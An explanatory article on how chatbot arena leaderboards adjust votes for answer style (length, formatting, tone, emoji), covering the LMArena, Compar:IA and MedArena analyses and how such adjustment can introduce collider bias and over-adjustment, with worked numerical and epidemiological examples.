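|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for length raised Claude 3 Opus two places and adjusting for markdown raised it eight, presumably because its answers stood out more for their light formatting than for their brevity. The announcement listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both adjustments it stayed sixth overall, though it rose from fourth to third on a subset of hard prompts. On the same subset, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

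LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational and that unobserved confounders could remain, such as a positive correlation between length and quality. It planned to address this with randomized trials of length and markdown. The same announcement said that style control offered a way to separate the effect of writing style from the content. That claim is too strong given the warning, because the regression has no measure of content.

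### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, LMArena added emoji and emotional tone to the regression because it suspected that newer models were winning votes by being more expressive. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the tone of each chatbot's responses, with instructions to ignore the user's messages. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for a positive one, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. Length still had a much larger coefficient, 0.238. The emoji coefficient was −0.004, so emoji count added almost nothing once the other features were included.

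Adding these features lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7. The estimated effect of a cheerful tone partly overlaps with the effects of other features. When LMArena removed the formatting features and kept only emoji and tone, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042.

The effect of tone on votes can depend strongly on the prompt. In a simple table of win rates by tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests that the very negative answers' wins came from users who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. The regression gives a very negative tone a single coefficient, −0.003, which probably averages over requests where insults win votes and requests where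 they lose them. The win rates are also not adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so very positive answers may have won partly because better models wrote them.

### Style control on Arena today

Style control is on by default for Arena's text ranking. It has been off by default for the search ranking since August 2025, while Arena studies the effects of style there. Arena says it uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because features are easy to add.

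Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says that style control measures stylistic elements of answers and corrects for their estimated influence on voters. It mentions formatting, length and tone as aspects of presentation, but doesn't specify which of them the default ranking adjusts for. Outsiders can examine the method in Arena-Rank, the open-source software that LMArena released in December 2025, which includes an example that calculates a style-controlled leaderboard.

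The regression also includes columns unrelated to style. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a column for each bias in the text, vision, search and document rankings. Correcting for screen position is easier to justify than correcting for length, because an answer's position can't make it more complete or easier to read.

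Arena's explanation of style control has changed too. In 2024, LMSYS said that adjusted scores would better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability". In July 2026, Arena wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because formatting and prose help people understand an answer. It was more worried that an attractive answer can hide errors, so it introduced a second, optional correction, in which automated search agents check the factual claims in a sample of answers. When a reader turns this option on, the results make up 25% of a model's score. Style control can't detect errors, so it lowers the score of a heavily formatted model whether or not the model is accurate.

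### The design of the Compar:IA study

The most detailed analysis of style in arena votes comes from the French arena Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues started with a public release of 641,277 conversation turns from July 2026. From each French conversation, they kept only the last vote that chose a winner, which left 137,293 votes. Their main analysis of formatting used 137,113 of these, covering 116 models with at least 100 battles each.

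They measured each answer as it stood when the user voted. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so counting the complete conversation would have included text the voter had not seen. They also removed the hidden reasoning that some models produce before their final answer.

The regression used by Zilinskas and colleagues has the same structure as Arena's, but it standardizes the raw difference between two answers, so a 20-token difference counts the same between two long answers as between two short ones. Their coefficients are therefore not directly comparable with Arena's. Arena's relative measure may suit length better, since Zilinskas and colleagues found that extra length had a much weaker association with winning among answers that were already long.

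The first statistical models each include one formatting feature, the next includes all five, and the last adds length and a set of language measures. Each figure below is the change in an answer's odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature, after accounting for which AI models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
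|---|---|---|---|
| Bold phrases | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The figures for code blocks in the middle column and for lists in the last column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the last regression, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds.

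The 19.0% for bold phrases converts to 30 rating points, which is the natural logarithm of 1.19 (0.174) multiplied by the scale factor of about 174. An answer with this advantage would win about 54% of the time against an otherwise equal opponent. The 11.0% in the last column converts to 18 points, or about 53% of votes.

The 95% confidence interval for that last figure is 8.8% to 13.6%. It is probably somewhat too narrow. The data do not identify users, so Zilinskas and colleagues had to treat votes from the same person as independent, although a person who likes bold type will probably like it in every conversation.

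### Why the associations shrink

The estimates for bold type shrink because the features tend to appear together. An answer with many bold phrases is usually long and usually has headers and lists. A regression that includes only bold phrases counts the effects of everything that accompanies them as effects of bold type.

Suppose one standard deviation more of either bold phrases or headers adds 0.10 to the log-odds of winning, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. An answer with one standard deviation more bold phrases then has, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more headers. A regression with bold phrases alone would estimate about 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16, or 17% higher odds. A regression with both would recover 0.10 for each, or 11% higher odds. For an answer with one standard deviation more of both, adding the estimates from two single-feature regressions would give 0.32 instead of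 the correct 0.20, because the shared part would be counted twice.

The joint estimates are right in this example because nothing else affects the votes. If length also mattered but wasn't in the regression, both estimates would still be too high. That may be why the French estimate for bold phrases fell again when the regression included length and language. The resulting 11.0% isn't necessarily the effect of bold type, since it could still include the influence of something nobody measured.

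Correlation also makes it hard to separate the effects of different features. If bold phrases and headers nearly always increase together, coefficients of 0.15 for bold and 0.05 for headers fit the votes almost as well as 0.10 for each. Both pairs subtract 0.20 from the strength of a model that uses one standard deviation more of each feature than its opponents. But a model that uses one standard deviation more bold phrases and the same number of headers loses 0.15 with the first pair and 0.10 with the second. So even when the separate coefficients are unstable, the adjusted ranking can be fairly stable for models with a typical combination of features, though less so for models with an unusual one.

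Features could also affect votes in combination, for example if bold phrases helped more in an answer already divided by headers. Zilinskas and colleagues tested all ten pairs of formatting features. No pair had a clear association with votes after correction for multiple testing, and including the pairs didn't improve the regression's predictions. They caution that the test could have missed particular combinations because some features are rare.

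### What a model's own constant removes

Each model's strength, β, is an intercept, a constant that absorbs whatever is the same in all of that model's battles. If a model always wrote 800 tokens, its good or bad results would be reflected in its β and would not make length look helpful. The style coefficients depend mainly on battles where two models' answers differ in style by more or less than usual for that pair.

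These constants make a large difference in the French data. Without them, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% when the regression included them. The figure for average sentence length fell from 23.7% to 2.3%. Popular models happened to write longer sentences, so a regression that didn't account for which model wrote each answer overstated voters' preference for long sentences.

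A model's constant is the same for all its answers, so it can't account for differences between them. Suppose a model gives full answers with bold headings to most prompts but refuses some requests in a single plain sentence. Voters reject the refusals because they don't help, but the regression attributes the other answers' advantage to their bold type. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals, correctness and prompt difficulty among the differences their regression doesn't control for.

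The adjustment also applies the regression's estimates from such variation to lasting differences between models. A model that always uses a lot of bold type loses points at the same rate as any other model, even if its own users would have voted the same way without the bold. In the French data, a model's change in rating depended almost entirely on how much it formatted its answers on average, with a correlation of −0.98.

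### Variety of vocabulary

In the full French regression, variety of vocabulary had the largest positive association with winning. A simple measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total, but this ratio falls as an answer gets longer because common words recur. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore also calculated the ratio within a moving window of 50 tokens and averaged the results. This version was almost unrelated to answer length. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 points.

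The association persisted with other measures of variety. It was 12.7% with a different index, 11.7% without common function words such as articles, and 13.3% without capitalized words, which removes many proper names. It was stronger for longer answers (16.5%) than for shorter ones (4.5%). The other language measures added little. The three readability formulas overlapped too much to interpret separately, and a larger share of long sentences was associated with 3.6% lower odds.

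Adjusting for vocabulary is questionable because vocabulary may reflect knowledge of the subject. Voters have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, whereas they can see bold type at a glance. According to Compar:IA, its live leaderboard adjusts only for length and formatting.

### Tasks and longer conversations

Using one coefficient for all votes also hides differences between task types. Bold text was positively associated with winning in eight of the nine task types that Zilinskas and colleagues reported, including advice (38.9%), summaries (34.7%) and writing (15.1%). The exception was translation, where there is little reason to emphasize words that were plain in the original. Its figure was −11.8%, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

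Code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning on requests for code, translations, and lists or tables, and with lower odds on writing requests. In the analysis of formatting alone, these associations nearly cancelled out, giving the overall figure of 0.8%. A ranking that uses this figure barely adjusts for code blocks, so it keeps whatever advantage they give on programming requests and whatever disadvantage they cause in prose. All the figures by task are exploratory, and about a third of the prompts fitted none of the categories.

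The association with bold text varied by subject, from 15.0% for education to 63.7% for politics and government. Some of these groups were small, so their order is uncertain.

With length and language included in the regression, the association with bold text was still much weaker in longer conversations (3.1%) than in single-message ones (15.8%). The association with vocabulary was only slightly weaker, at 13.7% compared with 16.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. About 89% of the votes came from single-message conversations, so these largely determine the overall coefficients. If the difference for bold text reflects how people vote rather than which users choose to continue, the adjustment overcorrects for bold text in longer conversations.

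### Changes in rank

Adjusting for the five formatting features left the French ratings similar overall, with a correlation of 0.985 between the original and adjusted scores. Even so, 87 of the 116 models had a statistically significant change in rating. The full adjustment, which also included length and language, moved 36 models by at least ten places. The largest changes were for models with distinctive styles:

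| Model | Places moved, formatting only | Places moved, full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | up 18 | up 43 |
| o4-mini | up 13 | up 28 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | down 21 | down 33 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | down 24 | down 35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | down 19 | down 48 |

The style features add little to predictions of individual votes. With formatting alone, the regression correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of the battles used to fit it, and adding length and language raised this to 64.2%. The original and formatting-adjusted scores predicted different winners in only 5.3% of battles. Ranks can still change a lot, because a small advantage repeated over thousands of battles is enough to separate models with similar scores.

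Zilinskas and colleagues don't treat these changes in rank as corrections. Models that format heavily fall because the regression subtracts points for formatting, whether the formatting misled voters or helped them. The researchers' comparison with capability benchmarks did not establish that either ranking was better.

### Clinicians' votes

*MedArena* applied the same kind of adjustment to votes from medical professionals. Users ask their own medical questions and vote between two randomly chosen models, and those in the United States must prove that they are licensed clinicians. They spend a median of 55 seconds and an average of 2.5 minutes on each comparison, possibly longer than a casual voter would. By November 2025, the site had collected 1,571 votes on 12 models.

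In *MedArena*, the preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others, a statistically significant difference. In a Bradley-Terry regression that also included headers, lists, bold type and citations, the length coefficient was 0.118 (95% confidence interval −0.073 to 0.322). *MedArena* concludes that length does not meaningfully contribute to perceived quality once other factors are controlled.

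The interval doesn't support such a firm conclusion. It runs from 7% lower to 38% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of relative length, which includes both no effect and the 28% increase (a coefficient of 0.249) that Chatbot Arena found in 2024 with a similar measure. Clinicians could prefer longer answers as much as the general public did, and the regression might still not detect it with so few votes. The comparison of medians also ignored which model wrote each answer, so part of the original difference may have arisen because popular models wrote longer answers.

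Bold type had a much larger coefficient of 0.631, which corresponds to 88% higher odds of winning. Lists had a coefficient of −0.399, which corresponds to 33% lower odds. Clinicians may dislike lists, but opposite signs can also arise when two features usually appear together, because it is then hard to separate their effects in a regression. For an answer with one standard deviation more of both, the coefficients add up to a net advantage of 0.232, which is smaller in size than either coefficient alone.

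The clinicians' explanations also make the length result harder to interpret. Only 153 votes came with a reason, and about a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, a larger share than concerned accuracy. More detailed answers are usually longer. If clinicians voted for longer answers because they contained more useful information, adjusting for length would remove part of what the clinicians said they wanted.

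The adjustment changed the ranking only modestly, with a correlation of 0.96 between the scores before and after. In the published table of ten models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1,139 to 1,093 points, behind GPT-4o at 1,110. The main text also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which moved from second place to first, leaving Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking third. The confidence intervals for the leading scores extend at least 35 points in each direction, so neither order at the top is certain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points, the largest increase in the table, but stayed in ninth place.

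## How controlling for style can create bias

A style adjustment compares answers with similar length and formatting. An answer's length depends partly on the habits of the model that wrote it and partly on how much substance it has. Answers of equal length from two equally good models can therefore differ in substance, so the adjustment can make one model look better than the other.

### A lead created by the adjustment

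Suppose a verbose model and a terse model each answer 1,000 prompts against the same opponent. Half of each model's answers are strong and half weak. Voters ignore length, so a strong answer wins 70% of the time and a weak one 30%. Among the verbose model's answers, 90% of the strong ones and 70% of the weak ones are long. For the terse model, the figures are 60% and 20%.

| | Long answers won | Short answers won | All answers won |
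|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose model | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Terse model | 240 of 400 (60%) | 260 of 600 (43.3%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The models tie overall, which is correct, but the terse model has a higher win rate among both long and short answers. Of the 2,000 answers, 60% are long. Standardizing to that mix gives win rates of 47.5% for the verbose model and 53.3% for the terse model, a false lead of nearly six points.

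The verbose model writes at length about almost everything, so only 450 of its 800 long answers (56%) are strong. The terse model usually writes at length only when the substance requires it, and 300 of its 400 long answers (75%) are strong. Among short answers, 25% of the verbose model's and 33% of the terse model's are strong. Length is a collider here because a model's habits and an answer's substance both affect it. These two causes are unrelated across all the answers but become related among answers of the same length.

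Mantel-Haenszel pooling of the two columns gives the terse model 1.28 times the verbose model's odds of winning, a lead of about 43 points on the arena scale. A regression has the same bias. It would also give length a positive coefficient, because each model's long answers win more often than its short ones, even though these voters don't care about length. More votes would only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values.

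If someone had graded every answer as strong or weak, the g-formula for the controlled direct effect would correctly give both models 50%, but arenas don't have such grades for ordinary votes.

### The birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists encountered this problem in data on newborns. Jacob Yerushalmy found that babies whose mothers smoked were more likely to die than other babies, but among babies of low birth weight, the smokers' babies were less likely to die. Above about 3,000 grams, the smokers' babies again had the higher death rate. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* lists similar crossovers between twins and single babies, between older and younger mothers, and between mothers with and without high blood pressure.

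Among small babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often, which makes smoking look protective. Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán (2006) used causal diagrams to propose another explanation, which *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) cites as an example of collider bias. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who explains that when a smoker's baby is small, smoking is probably the cause. When a non-smoker's baby is small, there must be some other cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be much deadlier.

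An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose smokers and non-smokers each have 10,000 babies. In each group, 200 babies are small because of a birth defect, and 20% of them die. Smoking makes another 800 babies small, and 2% of those die. Of all other babies, 0.5% die. The smokers lose 101 babies and the non-smokers 89, so smoking is harmful. Yet among small babies, the death rate is 5.6% for smokers (56 of 1,000) and 20% for non-smokers (40 of 200).

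Birth weight corresponds to an answer's length, and smoking corresponds to a model's tendency to write long answers. That tendency is enough to explain a long answer from a wordy model, but a long answer from a terse model suggests that the model had a lot of content to include.

Epidemiologists still debate how much of the paradox is due to collider bias. One alternative is to calculate death rates among all fetuses still at risk, instead of only among babies born at a given stage. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* examines a similar puzzle about preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. Preeclampsia's direct effect on infant deaths can appear protective after researchers separate it from the effect that occurs through premature birth.

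### How to detect collider bias

Collider bias is easiest to see in a randomized experiment, because the unadjusted comparison gives a reliable answer to check against. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed people a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court justice. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants were Democrats, and the extra sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale.

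Montgomery and colleagues then repeated the analysis in ways that a reviewer might request. When they controlled for the distance between each participant's ideology and Eid's perceived ideology, the estimated effect shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.257 among participants who thought Eid's views were close to their own and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest.

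These results are misleading because the endorsement also made Eid seem more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, the people who felt close to her rated themselves 4.6 on average if they had read about the endorsement and 3.7 if they hadn't. Participants had rated their own ideology before they read anything, so the endorsement can't have changed those ratings. The difference arose from selecting people by how close they later said they felt to her.

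An imbalance of this kind is the main sign of collider bias, and arena operators can check for it. When a site pairs models at random, every model gets a similar mix of prompts. But if one model's long answers respond to harder prompts than another's, or more often to programming prompts, the two sets of long answers are not comparable. Finding no imbalance makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two models can write long answers to the same kinds of prompt and still differ in how often those answers are right.

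Montgomery and colleagues also show that the distortion can arise even when the control variable has no effect on the outcome, like length in the first example. Even specialists often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had controlled for, or selected on, something the experiment could have changed.

### Over-adjustment

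Adjustment can also remove part of a real difference between two models with identical writing habits. Suppose 60% of model G's answers are strong and 40% of model H's are. For both models, 80% of strong answers and 30% of weak ones are long, and voters again ignore length. G wins 54% of its comparisons and H wins 46%. Standardizing to the overall mix of long and short answers changes these rates to 53% and 47%, which reduces G's lead by a quarter.

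G has more long answers only because it has more strong ones, so adjusting for length treats part of its advantage in substance as style. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that controlling for a consequence of a mediator partly controls for the mediator. Here the mediator is substance and its consequence is length. If every strong answer were long and every weak one short, the adjustment would remove G's whole lead.

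Over-adjustment and collider bias can occur together. If 60% of the verbose model's answers in the first example were strong instead of 50%, its overall win rate would be 54%, compared with 50% for the terse model. With the same weights as before, the adjusted win rates would be 51.1% for the verbose model and 53.3% for the terse model, which puts the worse model ahead.

Over-adjustment can make a difference larger, although researchers often assume it only makes differences smaller. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, more education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but the estimate after adjusting for smoking was 13 points. More educated women in the simulation smoked less, which offset most of the risk that education added in other ways, and the adjustment removed that offset. In general, adjusting for a mediator shrinks an effect when the part it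 removes works in the same direction as the rest, and exaggerates the effect or reverses its sign when the two parts work in opposite directions.

Such a change is an error when estimating the total effect, but it can be correct when estimating a controlled direct effect. Removing a quarter of G's lead is wrong for both estimands, because voters in that example would prefer G by eight points at any length.

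Length and substance can be nearly inseparable. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected human judgments of texts constructed to differ in quality, and in 99.3% of the comparisons the better text was also the longer one. People chose the better text 66.9% of the time, but we can't tell from those votes whether they were responding to quality or to length. Adjusting for which text was longer would leave almost no variation in which text was better.

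Over-adjustment has harmed reward models, which predict human preferences and guide the training of chatbots. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work that tried two ways of making such a model less sensitive to length. Both succeeded, but the model became worse at predicting preferences overall. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled.

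A drop in accuracy on requests that need a full answer is therefore one sign of over-adjustment. An analyst can also use prompts with known answers to check whether each model's longer responses are correct more often than its shorter ones. If they are, the length coefficient probably includes some of the effect of correctness.

### Extrapolation without overlap

Adjusting for length can fail even if length is unrelated to substance, because the models' response lengths may barely overlap. Suppose model J writes responses of 100 to 200 words, averaging 150, and wins 47.5% of its comparisons. Within that range, each additional 100 words raises its win rate by 5 points. Model K averages 900 words and wins 60%.

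To compare J and K at 900 words, the analyst has to predict how J would do with 750 more words than it usually writes. If the benefit of length continued at the same rate, J would win 85% and beat K easily. If extra words stopped helping beyond 300, J would win 55% and lose to K. J has no answers longer than 200 words, so the analyst can't tell from its votes which prediction is right. The regression's formula determines which prediction is used, and the confidence interval is calculated as if that formula were correct.

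Plotting each model's answer lengths or refitting the regression with a different curve for length will show this problem. If two curves fit the votes about equally well but rank the models differently, the ranking depends more on the choice of curve than on the votes.

### The Korean fine-tuning study

Han's study of a Korean language model gives an example of these problems and compares the adjustment with an experiment. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write plainly, using 519 answers that a program had rewritten. This reduced securities warnings by about 22 percentage points, as measured by both a strict automatic detector and a broader one.

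Adding length to a regression reversed the sign of this effect, and Han rejected the result as over-adjustment. Poor overlap in length may have contributed to the reversal, since the original model's answers were typically almost ten times as long as the trained version's. The regression had to estimate how often the original would give warnings in answers far shorter than it normally wrote. If it predicted too few warnings, the trained version would look better than the original.

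Han's experiment with assigned lengths used 192 prompts, 160 of which called for at least one warning. The table shows the trained version's rate of including the warnings minus the original's, in percentage points. The row without an assigned length comes from a set of 48 prompts.

| Assigned length | Broader detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22.3 | −21.8 |
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
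| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

When lengths are assigned, only the differences at 400 and 800 characters are statistically distinguishable from zero. Shortening the original model's answers reproduced most of the loss of warnings, so the sign of the regression estimate was probably wrong.

Han grouped the answers by the length requested rather than the length written. The models didn't follow the instructions exactly, and the original model typically wrote 1,062 characters when asked for 800. Grouping the answers by actual length would have brought back the selection that the experiment was meant to avoid, since a model may exceed the requested length on questions that need more explanation.

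A third version of the model had further training on answers containing the warnings. Its rate of giving them was 60 to 82 points higher than the original's at every assigned length, even at the 800-character setting, where its answers were shorter. Brevity alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from giving warnings. Han concludes that short answers are enough to produce most of the gap, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused it in the trained model.

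Nobody checked the detectors against human readers, and the detectors agreed with each other much more on some versions of the model than on others. The strict detector flagged 44% of the answers that the broader one flagged for the plain-writing version, and 99% for the version trained on warnings. Han could not confirm afterwards that the intended version had produced each set of answers about securities. The detectors agreed closely on the size of the gap, which is some reassurance about the measurement, but that agreement wouldn't reveal whether the wrong version had produced a set of answers.

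### Comparing only the answered questions

Han makes a related argument about a test of social bias called KoBBQ. Many of its questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown. A common measure of bias is the share of a model's answers that fit a stereotype, leaving out the questions it answered with "unknown".

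Further training for safety taught the plain-writing model to decline far more often. On a set of 8,139 questions, its stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, and only 11 of those 535 were to questions it had previously declined. Answers that went against a stereotype fell by a larger proportion, from 223 to 40. As a result, the stereotyped share of these two kinds of answers rose from 86% to 93%, which makes the model look more biased.

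The two shares describe different sets of questions, since both versions answered only about 35% of the questions that at least one of them answered. Han therefore doesn't treat the shares as evidence about what either version prefers. Multiplying each share by that version's answer rate gives a more useful measure, which is how often a user would see a stereotyped answer to such a question. This fell from 19.9% × 86.2% ≈ 17.2% to 7.2% × 93.0% ≈ 6.7%.

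The same problem arises in studies of discrimination. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, reanalysed an experiment in which US election officials received emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino senders and 70.5% of those from non-Latino white senders. Among the replies, friendliness was 3.5 points lower for Latino senders, but the officials who replied to one group may differ from those who replied to the other.

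Coppock tried three solutions. The first counted a missing reply as unfriendly, the same idea as Han's multiplied measure, and gave a gap of 6.1 points. The second used only matched pairs of officials who had both replied, assuming they would have replied to either name, and gave a gap of 5.6 points. The third made weaker assumptions and gave a range from 66 points against Latino senders to 65 points in their favour. The range is wide because we can learn little from the replies alone about officials who would have answered one name but not the other.

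### Dropped ties

Many analyses of arena votes keep only those that chose a winner. Whether a vote is a tie depends on the two answers, so excluding ties also selects on something that happens after the models have answered. It can remove a lot of data too. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of arena votes in which 30% to 40% were ties.

Suppose two models each have 1,000 comparisons with the same opponent. The first wins 400, loses 300 and ties 300. The second wins 300, loses 200 and ties 500. If a tie counts as half a win, both score 55%. If ties are excluded, the first scores 57% and the second 60%.

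Dropping ties can also exaggerate the influence of style. For example, voters might compare 1,000 pairs of equally good answers in which one answer has more bold type. They choose "tie" for 880 pairs, the answer with more bold type for 100, and the other answer for 20. The answer with more bold type wins 83% of the decisive votes, but only 54% of all votes if ties count as half a win. A style coefficient estimated only from decisive votes reflects only the voters who had a preference, so adjusting with it may lower the scores of models that use bold type by too much.

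Researchers disagree about when ties occur. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts and found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often ties occurred. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties were concentrated among pairs of models with nearly even votes. In either case, the votes that remain after dropping ties are not a random sample. If Tang and colleagues are right, dropping ties gives harder and more subjective prompts more weight in the ranking.

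Leaving ties out can still be reasonable for some purposes. Tang and colleagues found that ratings predicted later votes slightly better when ties didn't change the ratings. Lee discards ties to find the smallest number of votes that could reveal a difference between two models, and notes that counting ties would raise that number. Unlike these two uses, a ranking requires the decisive votes to represent all comparisons, so its publisher should check whether the order of the models changes when ties count as half a win.

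### Subsets that depend on the answers

Votes from longer conversations are also a selected group. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that users decide whether to continue. Some continue because an answer was interesting, and others because it missed the point. A publisher who wants a separate ranking for complex requests can avoid this problem by classifying the opening prompt, which the user wrote before any model replied.

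Missing measurements can select votes in a similar way. Zilinskas and colleagues needed several language measures for their full regression, and about 7% of votes lacked at least one. One measure uses a window of 50 tokens, so very short answers may be more likely to lack a value. In a regression on formatting alone, bold type was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning in the main set of votes and 20.4% higher odds in the smaller set with complete measurements. The difference is small, and some of it may come from the limits they placed on extreme values in the second analysis.

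An analyst can check for this kind of selection by comparing the share of each model's votes that the analysis drops. If it drops 5% of one model's votes and 30% of another's, the analyst should also run the analysis with every vote included.

### Long lists of controls

Adding controls that describe the prompt is often cautious, but adding controls that describe the answer is riskier, because each may carry some of the substance of what the model wrote. Smit and colleagues cite a review which found that in about seven in ten studies of multiple risk factors, researchers had adjusted every factor for all the others without considering which ones were consequences of the rest.

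The full French regression has 13 features, including the ratio of distinct words to total words, which falls as an answer gets longer. Each standard-deviation increase in this ratio was associated with 26.3% lower odds of winning, so its coefficient probably reflects some of the association between length and winning. Zilinskas and colleagues advise against interpreting this coefficient separately from those for length and formatting.

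Westergaard's advice to keep dividing the data until the result stops changing assumes that each division makes the groups more alike. This was reasonable when dividing Danish doctors by the towns they lived in. When the controls are features of a model's answer, the result could also stop changing because they have removed most of the difference in quality. Controlling for correctness, completeness and relevance would make good and bad models look nearly equal, and further controls would then change very little.

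A ranking that keeps changing as the analyst controls for more features of the answers is a warning sign of bias. For each feature, it helps to ask whether a better answer would tend to have more of it. Controlling for variety of vocabulary can create bias because better answers would tend to have more of it, but screen position doesn't raise this problem.

### When the bias is small

Collider bias can be too small to matter. Banack and colleagues explain that it tends to be largest when the exposure and the outcome both directly affect the collider. They expect less bias when the exposure affects the collider, and the collider and the outcome share a common cause. Style adjustment in arenas fits this second case, because a vote can't affect the length of an answer that already exists. The exposure is the choice of model, the outcome is the vote, and the answer's substance is the common cause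 of its style and the vote.

They give a formula for the largest possible bias in this situation:

$$\text{bounding factor} = \frac{R_1 S_1}{R_1 + S_1 - 1} \times \frac{R_0 S_0}{R_0 + S_0 - 1}$$

The risk ratios R and S measure how strongly the common cause is related to the outcome and to the collider, respectively. The subscripts 1 and 0 refer to the exposed and unexposed groups, which here would be two models. If all four ratios are 4, collider bias can multiply the true risk ratio by up to 5.2. If all four are 1.2, the bias can change the true risk ratio by at most about 6%.

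The bias in the first example shrinks in the same way when the relationships are weaker. Suppose 85% of the verbose model's strong answers and 75% of its weak ones are long, compared with 45% and 35% for the terse model. Each model still writes as many long answers as before, but the spurious lead falls from 5.8 points to 2.1. If the models keep their original length habits but strong answers win 60% of the time and weak ones 40%, the lead is 2.9 points. The bias also depends on how common the shared cause is. If only 2% of answers were strong, with the original habits and win rates, the lead would be about 0.7 points.

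Some researchers think collider bias gets too much of the blame for surprising results. Obese patients with certain diseases sometimes survive longer than thinner ones, and *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* cites calculations by Sperrin and colleagues in which collider bias was too small to explain such large differences. But the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often tiny, so a bias that a medical researcher could ignore may still change the models' ranking.

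Two equally good models with the same writing habits have the same proportion of strong answers at each length, so adjusting for length creates no difference between them. The risk of bias is greatest for models that write unusually long or short answers, and the adjustment also changes these models' scores the most.

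## Experiments that change style while keeping content fixed

A regression on existing votes compares different answers, and long answers usually differ from short ones in more than length. An experiment can instead compare two versions of the same answer. The experimenter decides which version is longer, so the quality of the original answer can't explain the difference in length.

In an earlier example, long answers won 60% of the time and short ones 50%, which could happen whether voters liked length or ignored it. An experimenter could find out which was true by adding harmless padding to a random half of the short answers. The padded answers will win 60% of the time if voters like length, and still 50% if they ignore it.

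*Worth the Wait?* (2026) changed only how an answer appeared on the screen. The same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once, so content can't explain the gap. Most style features are harder to isolate. Lengthening an answer, for example, also changes its words.

Experimenters also have to choose what to compare each version with. Showing the two versions side by side draws attention to their one difference, which may be why Bakshi and colleagues found unusually decisive votes between near-copies of a model. Showing each voter one version, chosen at random, alongside another model's answer is more realistic for a ranking, but takes about four times as many votes. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect that raises a win rate from 50% to 54%, an experimenter needs about 1,200 votes when the versions are side by side and 4,900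 when each is compared with another model's answer.

### Markdown and plain prose

Reformatting an answer can leave most of its wording unchanged. *Judging the Judges* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce markdown and plain-prose versions of answers to 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. Each LLM judge compared every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for one position. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an unbiased judge should score zero. The length scores, most of them given earlier, come from a separate set of padded answers and are included for comparison.

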